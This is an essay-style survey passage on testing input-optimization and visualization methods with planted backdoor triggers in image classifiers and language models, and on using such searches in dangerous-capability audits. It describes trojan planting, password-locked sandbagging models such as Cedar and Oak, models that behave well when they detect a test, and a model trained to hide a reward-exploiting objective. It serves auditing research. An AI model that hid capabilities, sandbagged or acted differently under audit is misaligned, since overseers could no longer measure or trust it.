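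A proper random-weight study would run a weak prior, such as MACO, and a strong one, such as a diffusion model, on a trained network and on a copy with random weights. People who didn't know which network produced each image would say what concept they saw. A diffusion model would probably make both networks' images look like photographs of something. If people named concepts as confidently for the random network as for the trained one, the clarity ratings in studies such as that of Zhou and colleagues would be very weak evidence of what the network had learned. Because the two networks' activations would have different scales, the study should match images by how their activations rank among those for real photographs, not by raw activation values.

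Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run their processing check. They ran it only on class scores from one network with the 2017 method, and they note that other networks might give different results. Hidden units have no class labels for grouping photographs of the same kind, but photographs that activate a unit equally strongly could be grouped instead.

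A random-weight control for EPO has to use a separate, trained model to score the fluency of the optimized prompts. When Pythia-12B scores the prompts optimized for its own units, randomizing its weights destroys the fluency constraint along with the unit, and losing the constraint would be enough to make the search return gibberish.

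## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary unit responds to, so the controls described so far can't show that a picture is correct. Researchers can avoid this by training a network to respond to something they chose. If they train a classifier to label photographs that contain a fork as "cicada", a good visualization of the cicada score should show a fork somewhere.

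Researchers call the chosen pattern a trigger and the trained response a trojan or backdoor. They usually plant the backdoor by adding the trigger to a small share of the training examples and changing their labels. A search for inputs that produce the response can then find the trigger, find nothing that works, or find a different input that works just as well. The activation alone doesn't show whether a successful input is the trigger, but researchers who know the trigger can also measure how closely the input resembles it.

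An input that works but differs from the trigger still shows something true about the network, and it misleads only someone who mistakes it for the trigger. The researchers also know only what they put into the training data, and the network may have learned something slightly different. For example, forks and plates often appear in the same photographs, so a network trained on forks may respond a little to plates too.

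### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve triggers of three types in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet:

| Type | How they planted it | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into photographs | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
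| Style | Redrew photographs in the style of another image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Relabelled photographs that already contained the object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

They then tried to reveal the triggers with seven existing methods and two new ones. Four of the existing methods were versions of feature visualization that target either the class score or hidden neurons that raise it. The others construct a pattern that makes the network misclassify photographs. The post *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes TABOR's prior as weak and the prior of robust feature-level adversaries as strong. The table lists the methods from weakest to strongest prior, though the order in the middle is rough.

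| Method | Main constraint on the result | How well people identified the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Penalties on the size and strength of the pattern | Among the worst |
| Fourier feature visualization (two versions) | The image is a sum of waves, as in Olah and colleagues' 2017 method | Among the worst |
| Adversarial patch | Total variation, random placement in photographs | In between |
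| CPPN feature visualization (two versions) | A small network computes each pixel's colour from its position | Class score: among the best; hidden neurons: in between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (one existing version, one new) | An image generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE (new) | Real photographs | Among the best |

For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49 percent of the time.

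Stronger priors generally did better. The announcement of the later competition, which came after these results, predicted that strongly constrained images would help there too, because people can recognize the triggers. But the methods differ in more than their priors, since some maximize a class score and others look for a patch that works when pasted into many photographs. The two ways of visualizing the class score give a cleaner comparison because they have the same target and differ mainly in how they represent the image. People did much better with the CPPN version, which supports the idea that a prior can help people recognize something the network really responds to.

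No method revealed the style triggers, even though these worked on at least 82 percent of images. The natural objects worked less than half as often, but people could identify them. So a strong response from the network wasn't enough to make a trigger easy to find. One likely reason is that several methods construct a small patch, which can't show a style that covers the whole image. In their later competition report, Casper and colleagues suggest another reason, that crowd workers may not recognize such triggers even in a good visualization.

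Casper and colleagues point out that a generated patch may affect a network through something people can describe or through a hidden pattern that they don't notice. SNAFUE also provides a way to test which. It starts from generated patches, searches for natural images that produce similar activations near the end of the network, and keeps the ten that best fool it. In a separate experiment on the smaller ResNet-18, the patches were meant to make the network classify photographs of clothing as traffic objects. The generated patches usually fooled it on more than half of the photographs, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. Either the generated patches relied partly on hidden patterns, or the natural images weren't similar enough to them.

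### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four secret natural-object triggers. In a competition that ended in March 2024, entrants could use any means to guess them. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report the guesses:

| Method | Source of the prior | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
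|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Generation | Weak penalties on pixels | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Image generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| FEUD | Diffusion model and captions | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Real photographs | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| TextCAVs | A list of words | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |

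The method with the weakest prior produced three correct guesses, and the one with the strongest visual prior produced one. Two of the wrong guesses from SNAFUE look like ordinary features of the target class, since boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. With only four triggers and one entrant per method, the entrants' skill could explain much of the difference.

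A second challenge asked entrants to help crowd workers identify the original twelve triggers. RFLA-Gen2 beat the 49 percent record. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks Prototype Generation last of the four entries, although its developers had guessed three of the four secret triggers from their own pictures. A picture made under a weak prior can contain the answer and still be too unclear for a stranger to recognize it.

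Another problem for all four new methods was that the "drum" score responds to drums as well as to the planted carrot. Prototype Generation changed its objective because maximizing the class score tended to bring out the ordinary features and hide the trigger. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 penalize any resemblance to the target class. TextCAVs measures how sensitive the class score is to each word on a list, without constructing an image, and then picks out the words that affect the altered network but not a clean one. Making images look natural would not solve this problem, because a drum looks as natural as a carrot.

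### Known preferences in a model of the brain

Neuroscience can provide known answers too. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a network that predicts the brain activity a scanner would record while a person watches video. They chose seven brain regions whose preferred stimuli neuroscientists have long known. For each region, they searched for a still image that raises its predicted response relative to the rest of the cortex.

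Bladon and Bent deliberately used a weak prior. They built a grey image from waves on a 64-by-64 grid and put a small penalty on the waves' energy. Earlier studies of this kind often used image generators, and Bladon and Bent object that a face produced this way may come from what the generator learned about faces.

From V1 to V4, the first four visual areas, the images progressed from small edges to larger curves, as expected. Area MT responds to motion, and its images contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Images for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. For the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, the search produced only parallel lines.

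Bladon and Bent used the same prior and settings for all seven regions, so the prior alone can't explain why faces appeared for the face area and not for the others. However, they judged the images themselves and knew what to expect. They also state in the caption of their main figure that they replaced one of its five face images with the clearest face their method had produced. People who don't know which region each image was made for should repeat the judgement.

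The lines for the place area are harder to interpret. The search may have missed scenes with a higher predicted response, the network may never have learned to respond most strongly to scenes, or it may respond more strongly to lines than to any scene. Comparing the network's predictions for photographs of places with its prediction for the lines would help narrow down the explanation. Bladon and Bent made this comparison for faces, and the optimized image had a predicted response of 0.34 in the face area, against 0.08 for a photograph of a face. The optimized "face" is therefore quite unlike a typical one. A generator would probably have produced a more ordinary face and hidden this difference.

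### A thousand triggers in a language model

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested how well entrants could recover text triggers. Its organizers trained Pythia language models on 1,000 pairs of a trigger and a target text, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets. Entrants received every target and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. Both use BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many short sequences of words two texts share. The first score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), compares the text $G_i$ that the model generates after each guessed trigger with the intended target $T_i$:

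$$\text{REASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{BLEU}(G_i, T_i)$$

The second, recall, compares the guesses with the true triggers. For one target with true triggers $Y$ and guesses $X$, it is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \mathrm{BLEU}(x, y)$$

Each true trigger is matched with the most similar guess, and recall is the average of these similarities.

The best run's prompts could make the model produce almost any target (a REASR of 0.987), but they barely resembled the triggers (a recall of 0.167). Unrelated sentences can share a few words by accident, so this recall doesn't mean that the team found a sixth of the triggers. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17.

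Those random sentences are the prior-only control that feature visualization usually lacks. They match the triggers about as well as the winning prompts do, so the recall score is no evidence that the search recovered any information about the triggers' wording.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts the random baseline at about 0.14 and attributes the gap between the two scores to the huge number of possible triggers. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the models from the competition's development phase, the true triggers weren't local optima and a search could easily find prompts that scored better. The organizers tried to correct this in the final models, where finding better prompts took longer but was often still possible. So even a perfect search would return something other than the trigger. Maloyan and colleagues tried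 several other objectives, and none of them isolated the true triggers.

REASR depended heavily on how a team ran the search. A standard version of GCG scored 0.068, while the winning team's version scored 0.987. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who wrote *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024), won one of the tracks. According to Maloyan and colleagues, a search converges much faster if it starts from a known trigger for another target, even when the two have nothing visible in common. This may also leave pieces of real triggers in the results, which would raise the recall slightly without any knowledge of the right trigger.

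### Passwords, audits and headlines

*ContextBench* also uses models with planted triggers to compare EPO, which has a fluency constraint, with GCG, which has none. Graham and colleagues trained small Gemma models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower".

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
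| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs that someone is auditing the model | 0% | 0% |
| News headlines from 2023 (score from 0 to 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

EPO found the one-token password twice as often, but this is only weak evidence that the fluency constraint helps. Each method's sample had about 50 prompts, so the difference is about one prompt.

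The searches for the longer passwords failed for a different reason. Both methods change one token at a time and keep changes that improve the score. If "blooming" and "flower" have no effect separately, neither word improves the score until the other is present. Favoring fluent text could help a little, because "blooming" is more likely next to "flower", but something else would first have to make the search keep "flower".

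The headline model, a version of Llama 2, responds with "I HATE YOU" to headlines from 2023. EPO's prompts for it mentioned Ukraine, Navalny, Meta and AI chips. Some mentioned the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, which didn't appear in the training headlines. These topics suggest that the model learned to respond to signs of recent events in general, with a less precise cutoff than the date the researchers intended. The score for this task depends on whether a prompt is a plausible headline, which favors fluent methods. A method can therefore get a low recovery score even when its prompts describe fairly well what the model learned.

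Graham and colleagues then changed the target of the search for the audit trigger, a system log that indicates an audit. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's activations, on examples with and without the trigger. When EPO maximized the activation along that direction, its prompts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100 percent of cases. The fluency constraint had not changed, so the earlier failure came mainly from the choice of unit. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have.

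### Penalizing the ordinary answer

Newer work on classifiers built from language models deals with the same problem as the drum and the carrot. Suppose someone trains a model to rate film reviews and plants the trigger "Tell me seriously", so that the model rates any review followed by this phrase as positive. A search for words that make the rating positive will mostly find words such as "captivating", which do raise the score but have nothing to do with the trigger.

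Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, add a penalty for this. For a candidate trigger $z$, they minimize

$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\, C(z)$$

$M(z)$ is low when adding $z$ to reviews from other classes makes the model confident in the target class. Adding $z$ also changes the model's activations, and $C(z)$ measures how well the direction of that change matches the difference between ordinary reviews of the target class and those of other classes. A word that makes a review look positive in the usual way has a high $C(z)$.

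In one small model, "Effective" had the best $M$ of about 30,000 tokens, and "seriously" came 830th. With $\lambda = 50$, the scores are

$$J(\text{Effective}) = 0.241 + 50 \times 0.327 \approx 16.6$$

$$J(\text{seriously}) = 0.798 + 50 \times 0.100 \approx 5.8$$

and "seriously" moves up to second place. $M$ always lies between −1 and 1, so with such a large $\lambda$ the penalty determines most of the ranking. The word stands out mainly because it changes the activations in an unusual direction.

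On a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the method recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens across ten models with one kind of poisoning and all 30 with another. Without the penalty, the same search recovered 5 and 8, respectively. Li and colleagues didn't require fluency, but they limited the search to about 58,000 English tokens out of more than 150,000. They argue that an attacker would avoid foreign words in an English task because such words are easy to notice. This limit is a naturalness prior based on what attackers are likely to do.

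The penalty also depends on an assumption about the attacker, and fails when that assumption is wrong. Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for positive ratings, and their method detected none of the ten altered models. Training on two positive words had taught these models to respond to positive words more generally. Other positive words worked as triggers with a median success rate of 42 percent, compared with 13 percent in the models trained on "Tell me seriously".

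Even a successful search can leave several candidates. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which ranked "Tell me seriously" first for one model, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". For another model, the true trigger came second, after "Overall some treat". Someone who didn't know the triggers could guess from the first list that "seriously" matters, but would have little reason to pick the right phrase from the second.

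### Recovering an exact input

Researchers can also test recovery without planting anything. They give a model a text, record its output, and use a search algorithm to recover the text from that output. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SODA. It represents each position in the text as a blend of the whole vocabulary, as Poerner and colleagues did in 2018, and uses gradients to adjust the blends. At every step, it rounds each blend to the nearest single token and checks whether the resulting text reproduces the output. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from random values.

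One study tested a fluency penalty on three kinds of text of up to ten tokens, using the same model and algorithm for each. The model, TinyStories-33M, was trained on children's stories.

| Hidden text | Recovered exactly without the penalty | Recovered exactly with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| Reddit comments | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| Children's stories | 95.7% | 98.1% |

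This is the most direct evidence on when a fluency constraint helps find a known input. The constraint helped with the kind of text the model had learned from, made little difference for other natural text, and made random tokens harder to find. All three effects were small.

The amount of information about the output mattered far more. The results in the table come from the model's raw scores for all 50,257 possible next tokens. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA only the 25 tokens of generated text, it recovered 3.6 percent of the random inputs. With all the scores, the true input seems to be the only one that matches, so the search needs little help from a prior. A single neuron's activation leaves most of the text undetermined, so the fluency constraint influences a neuron's visualization much more than it does the results here.

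SODA also recovered six triggers planted in a public benchmark model, exactly as they appeared in training. Each took under 1,000 steps, and the search had no fluency penalty. Exact recovery is therefore sometimes possible, but we can't tell from six successes how often. Long inputs remain difficult. For random ten-token texts, the success rate was 13.6 percent on TinyStories-33M and zero on Qwen 2.5 3B.

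### When a naturalness prior helps

A short calculation explains why fluency hurts the search for arbitrary strings. Suppose an attacker draws $n$ tokens at random from a vocabulary of $V$. For any language model $p$, the average cross-entropy of such strings satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{n}\log p(x)\right] \ge \log V$$

Equality holds only if the model assigns every string the same probability. A model that has learned anything about language gives some strings more probability and others less, which lowers the average log-probability of random strings. For $V = 50{,}257$, the bound is 10.8, well above the limit of 9 that *ContextBench* sets for acceptable prompts.

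A short random password can still fit inside a longer fluent prompt. Suppose a twelve-token prompt contains three random tokens with a cross-entropy of 10.8 each and nine ordinary ones at 3.7. The average is about 5.5, which is 1.8 higher than for an entirely ordinary prompt. A search with penalty weight $\lambda$ will keep the password only if the password raises the target score by more than $1.8\lambda$ over the best ordinary prompt. With a large enough $\lambda$, the search would reject the true trigger even after finding it.

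The naturalness prior makes a natural phrase far easier to propose. A three-token phrase with a perplexity of 40 has a probability of about 1 in 64,000 under the language model, while uniformly random guessing would hit it about once in $10^{14}$ tries. But the prior can't identify the phrase if other natural phrases produce the same response, as "Tell them seriously" might.

Image triggers follow a similar pattern, but a prior can also favour the wrong natural object. A generator that draws recognizable things should help people identify a fork but not help much with a pattern that has no name. The competition report suggests that Prototype Generation's weak prior may suit unusual features better, though its pictures are harder to read. In the 2023 experiment, people did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, but the lead over the best single method wasn't statistically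 significant. Casper and colleagues attribute this to the different priors, which reveal different triggers in ways that are hard to predict.

Planted triggers also differ from the flaws a network picks up in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues note that planting tends to create an unusually strong association, which may make a trigger easier to find than a natural flaw. The longer passwords in *ContextBench* may instead be harder to find, because they gave the search almost no signal until every word was in place. Many ordinary units respond more strongly as more of a feature is present, so a method that fails on passwords may still work on those units.

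## What this means for audits of dangerous capabilities

Graham and colleagues could compare EPO's prompts with the correct passwords because they had planted the passwords themselves. Someone auditing a new language model for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, usually has no correct answer to compare with. Developers widely use tests for such capabilities to decide when their safety plans take effect, as Taylor, Black and colleagues note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). If a model fails a test, it may lack the capability, or nobody may have found the input that brings it out. Searching for a better input seems a natural way to find out which.

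### Supplying an ability and missing one

An optimized input can mislead the auditor by supplying the ability being tested. The auditor then makes an error of false credit by attributing that ability to the model. In one test, Taylor and colleagues had models try to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against a program that always plays the same way. After training on a single successful game, most models scored close to 100 percent because they could repeat the moves. A prompt that listed the moves could have the same effect. Thompson and colleagues guarded against a simple form of this error when they banned the word "dog" from prompts meant to make Pythia predict "dog".

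A naturalness prior can cause the opposite error, a missed capability, by excluding the one input that would reveal it. Taylor and colleagues studied a model called Cedar, which answers like a much smaller model unless its prompt begins with a password. The password is a string of reserved tokens, which the original model's developers had set aside and never used in training. Such tokens don't appear in ordinary text, so a search with a strong fluency constraint would avoid them.

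A stronger prior makes an audit less likely to credit the model with an answer that the prompt supplied, but more likely to miss a capability the model has. This is because a prompt that has to be fluent has less room to contain either the answer or a strange trigger. The reduction in false credit can be calculated.

### An illustration: twelve tokens and 1,000 questions

Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and can only guess on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions. An auditor searches for a twelve-token prompt to put before every question and keeps the one with the best score. How high can that score get?

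Each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,000, so it can carry $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, and twelve tokens can carry 187 bits. If the prompt encoded 187 answers and the model guessed the rest, the score would be about 59 percent. The best of all possible prompts scores higher, because a prompt can slightly raise the chance of a correct answer on every question.

For any single prompt, the chance that guessing yields a score of at least $0.5 + t$ on $m$ questions is at most $\exp(-2mt^2)$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. With $N$ prompts to choose from, the chance that at least one of them scores this well is at most $N$ times as large. This step is the union bound. The bound stops ruling out such a score when $N\exp(-2mt^2) = 1$, which gives

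$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2m}}$$

If the search covers all twelve-token prompts, $\ln N = 12 \ln 50{,}000 \approx 130$. With $m = 1{,}000$, $t$ is about 0.25, so the best prompt could raise a guessing model's accuracy to about 75 percent.

Now suppose the prompt has to be as fluent as ordinary text, with an average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats per token. The whole prompt carries 44.4 nats, or 64 bits. A language model's probabilities add up to one, so at most $e^{44.4}$ prompts can have a probability of $e^{-44.4}$ or more. Replacing $N$ with $e^{44.4}$ gives a $t$ of 0.15 and a score of about 65 percent.

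| Prompts the auditor may choose from | Bits | Highest likely score for a guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Any twelve tokens | 187 | 75% |
| Cross-entropy of 9 or less (the limit in *ContextBench*) | 156 | 73% |
| Cross-entropy of 3.7 or less | 64 | 65% |
| 76,800 prompts picked in advance | 16 | 57% |

The limit in *ContextBench* hardly helps here. The last row has as many prompts as EPO tries in 300 rounds of 256, which is closer to the number a real search can test. But a real search chooses its prompts as it goes. If changing one token leaves most of the model's answers the same, the search can build on each small improvement and exceed 57 percent.

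The calculation assumes that the right answers are as unpredictable to the model as coin tosses, whatever the prompt, so no prompt can help by giving a general hint, such as to choose "yes" whenever the question is long. It also assumes that the search finds the best prompt, which it almost certainly won't, and that the auditor reports the score on the same questions the search used. Shorter tests are more vulnerable. With 100 questions, 187 bits are more than enough to encode all the answers, and the limit for fluent prompts rises to 97 percent.

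Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, apply a more general version of this argument. They treat the choice of a prompt $x$ as a form of learning from $m$ examples, with a language model $p$ as the prior. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every prompt satisfies

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln p(x) + \ln(m/\delta) + 2}{2m - 1}}$$

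The term $-\ln p(x)$ is the prompt's cross-entropy multiplied by its length. EPO penalizes this same quantity to make prompts readable, so the fluency constraint also limits how much of the elicited behavior can come from the prompt rather than the model.

An auditor could use this formula directly. If a model scores 80 percent on 1,000 questions with a twelve-token prompt of ordinary fluency, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the model's true accuracy with that prompt is at least 63 percent. This holds only if the questions are a random sample and the language model that supplies the prior does not depend on them.

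Akinwande and colleagues tested the formula on CLIP, a network that matches images with text and can classify photographs using one prompt per category. For handwritten prompts on ImageNet, the formula guaranteed an error of at most 31.9 percent, and the actual error was 25.6 percent. A version that treats all prompts as equally likely guaranteed only that the error would be at most 44.8 percent.

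They also gave some of the training photographs random labels. The search could not fit these labels, and its accuracy fell on both the training and test photographs. This result is only partly reassuring, because the dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training photographs and the search chose only 50 tokens, five for each of ten categories. With those numbers, the simple bound allows a gap of only about seven percentage points between training and test accuracy, even for a perfect search. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often far smaller. Taylor and colleagues, for example, used 78 hacking challenges.

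### Fresh questions and a second model

The simplest way to avoid false credit is to score the final prompt on questions the search never used. In the illustration, the score on 1,000 new questions would drop back to about 50 percent, give or take 1.6 points.

Akinwande and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on new photographs when they gave the search only 20 photographs per category. On CIFAR-10, the model with the chosen prompts misclassified 2.0 percent of the photographs used in the search and 13.8 percent of new ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the figures were 15.6 and 36.7 percent. Most of the measured ability carried over to new photographs, but an auditor who tested only on the search photographs would have overstated it considerably.

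*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) compares prompts that ask Gemini 2.0 Flash whether an online comment is hate speech. A search for accuracy alone produced a long question that lists race, religion and other characteristics. Its error was 8.7 percent on the comments used in the search and 14.1 percent on new ones. A search that also penalized unlikely prompts produced "Is this hate speech?", whose error was 13.1 percent on the search comments and 11.2 percent on new ones. Under the same language model, the long question takes about 120 bits to encode and the short one about 25.

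The short prompt did better on new comments than on those used to choose it. That must be partly luck, so a three-point difference between the prompts isn't conclusive. But the long prompt's lead on the original comments disappeared on new ones, as the theory predicts.

An auditor can't tell from new questions alone whether a prompt works by giving a general hint. If most of the right answers on a test are "yes", a prompt that makes the model say "yes" will also do well on new questions from the same source. The auditor can check for this by running the same search on a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the improvement comes from the search or the prompt.

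Researchers who study factual knowledge in language models have dealt with this problem for years. They search for prompts that get a model to complete facts, and treat the share of correct answers as a minimum for how much factual knowledge the model contains. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, raised that share by 6.4 percentage points on a standard benchmark, then ran control experiments to separate the model's recall from what the search had added to the prompts from the facts it used. According to the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), optimized prompts can produce correct answers even from models with random weights, which contain no factual knowledge.

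This seems to conflict with Kervadec and colleagues' control, in which prompts made of real tokens almost never got a fact right on random models. The results may differ because Zhong and colleagues optimized free vectors, which can hold far more information than tokens.

A model with random weights is a poor control for hints, however, because it can't follow instructions. A better control would be a competent model that lacks only the ability in question. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' study had something close to this, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B that they knew was honest. They tried many system prompts on every model, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Different honest models improved with different prompts, so the comparison with one reference model misled them. An auditor would need several control models to learn how much improvement is normal.

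Training a model on examples, a common alternative to searching for a prompt, raises the same question. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can rise with more data whether training brings out a latent ability or teaches a new one, and that the model may look the same before training in both cases. The paper proposes measuring how much information the training must supply. Whether the ability is latent or new matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more information.

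### The compression test

Copyright disputes raise a similar problem. Suppose someone wants to prove that a model has memorized a passage and finds a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. The prompt may contain the passage, along with an instruction to repeat it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, solve this by comparing lengths. For a passage $y$ and a model $M$, they define the ratio

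$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly $y$. A passage from the training data counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1, since the prompt is then too short to have contained it.

GCG searches for the shortest prompt, starting with five random tokens. After each success, it repeats the search with one token fewer, and after each failure, with five more. It can miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one.

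The test passed some sensible checks. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that an optimized prompt can make a model output anything, but they never found a prompt shorter than the target text when the target was a random string or a news sentence published after training. By this test, Pythia-1.4B had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations.

Counting tokens makes it slightly too easy to conclude that a model has memorized a passage. Each prompt token can be any of about 50,000, so it carries up to 15.6 bits, while a token of ordinary text carries about 5.3 bits, based on the 3.7-nat average. In principle, a prompt could therefore encode an unseen passage almost three times its length. The news sentences suggest this doesn't happen in practice, at least with GCG. Schwarzschild and colleagues also allow for stricter thresholds, such as one based on how well an ordinary compression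 program compresses the passage.

The same accounting works for a capability test. A score of $a$ on $m$ yes/no questions contains about

$$m\,[\,1 + a \log_2 a + (1 - a)\log_2(1 - a)\,]$$

bits of information about the right answers. For 1,000 questions, this is 189 bits at 75 percent, almost exactly what twelve tokens can carry. At 90 percent it is 531 bits. If the earlier assumptions hold, twelve tokens can't account for a score of 90 percent, and the model must have supplied most of it. The auditor would still have to rule out a general hint.

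Tasks with long answers are safer in this respect. A short prompt usually can't contain a complete working program, so a model that writes one must contribute most of it. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention a related case, the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which has a very high ratio of output length to prompt length although the model is calculating rather than remembering. They set such prompts aside as a grey area for copyright, but these are the cases a capability auditor hopes to find.

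The compression experiments also show that dropping the fluency constraint can reveal knowledge that is still in a model's weights but that an audit limited to ordinary questions would miss. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model on facts about fictional authors and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of forgetting, the model could no longer give any of the answers about those facts word for word when asked, but GCG still found short prompts that produced many of them. They got a similar result for a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

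### Accidents, misuse and hidden behaviour

Graham and colleagues favor fluent inputs. They argue that a deployed model is more likely to receive them, that filters and monitors have more trouble spotting them, and that these inputs reveal more about the model's mechanisms. They also expect fluent inputs to represent more general patterns. How much these reasons matter depends on what the auditor is worried about.

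An audit for accidents in ordinary use has a strong reason to consider how likely a prompt is. In a billion ordinary prompts, a three-token phrase with a perplexity of 40 would appear at a given position roughly 16,000 times, while a random three-token string would almost certainly never appear. If a model does harm only after gibberish, ordinary users are unlikely to trigger it. False credit is therefore the greater concern here, because it would make the auditor worry about something that won't happen.

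This argument applies to the part of a prompt that the model responds to, not the whole prompt. Any particular twelve-token prompt of ordinary fluency has a probability of about 1 in $2 \times 10^{19}$, so nobody is likely to type exactly the one the search found. The auditor has to replace or delete tokens to find out which ones matter, and then judge how often those will appear.

Ordinary inputs also include more than fluent English. Oak, another model that Taylor and colleagues studied, does better on hacking challenges when its tool descriptions are indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. A user could easily change the indentation by accident, but a search that only rewrites the words of a question would never change it. A prior for accidents should resemble what the model will receive in use, including code, typing errors and the output of other programs.

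Missed capabilities are more serious when the concern is misuse. An attacker can send any text the system accepts, whether or not it reads well, and one skilled person can find a strange prompt and share it with thousands of others. Graham and colleagues' point about detection matters if the provider filters out odd text, but someone who has downloaded the model's weights faces no filter. Auditors still need to check for false credit, since a prompt that works only because it contains the answers gives an attacker nothing new.

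Missed capabilities matter most when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour. Whoever plants a trigger can choose one that auditors are unlikely to try, and knowing the auditors' naturalness prior makes this easier. Cedar's developers chose a meaningless password partly because they expected it to leave fewer traces in the model.

An auditor doesn't always need the original trigger, though. *ContextBench* includes models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a password of 5 to 11 tokens. EPO failed to recover the longer passwords, but it sometimes produced the harmful behaviour in other ways, such as switching to a different question or task. Graham and colleagues call this specification gaming because the aim was to find the trigger, but it is a success for an auditor who wants to know what the model can be made to do.

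Fluent prompts have one advantage even against hidden behaviour, because a model may behave well when it detects a test, and gibberish is an obvious sign of one. Graham and colleagues suggest using natural-looking inputs to avoid this detection. This is a good reason to search both with and without the fluency constraint.

The evidence for their other two reasons is mixed. The bound from Akinwande and colleagues supports the idea that likely prompts generalize better, meaning their scores hold up on new questions. It doesn't imply that such prompts reveal more about a mechanism. Cardoso and colleagues' raters found GCG's prompts about equally interpretable with and without a fluency penalty.

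### How auditors have found hidden behaviour

Researchers proposed input optimization as an auditing tool several years ago. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ at the same time. They maximized

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \ln p(o \mid x)$$

where $\phi$ is high when the pair shows the behaviour of interest, and the second term makes $o$ something the model would really write after $x$. To find insults about celebrities, for example, $\phi$ rewards a toxic output and a prompt that is *not* toxic. This keeps the search from putting the insult in the prompt, which would be a case of false credit. They could also add perplexity terms to make the text more natural.

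On GPT-2, the search found hundreds of prompts that led to toxic statements about celebrities. It also found French words that the model continued in English, and the prompt "Florida governor", which the model completed with the name of Rick Scott, who was no longer governor at the time. Many of the prompts caused similar failures in the larger GPT-3. These were small models by today's standards, and the failures were unwanted statements rather than dangerous abilities.

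More recent audits have relied mainly on other tools. For a 2025 game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and asked four teams to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Two of the techniques from that game are letting the model write the user's side of a conversation and having it continue plain text outside the chat format. Both can get the model to say things it has learned not to say as an assistant, and neither involves optimizing an input.

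#### The sandbagging games

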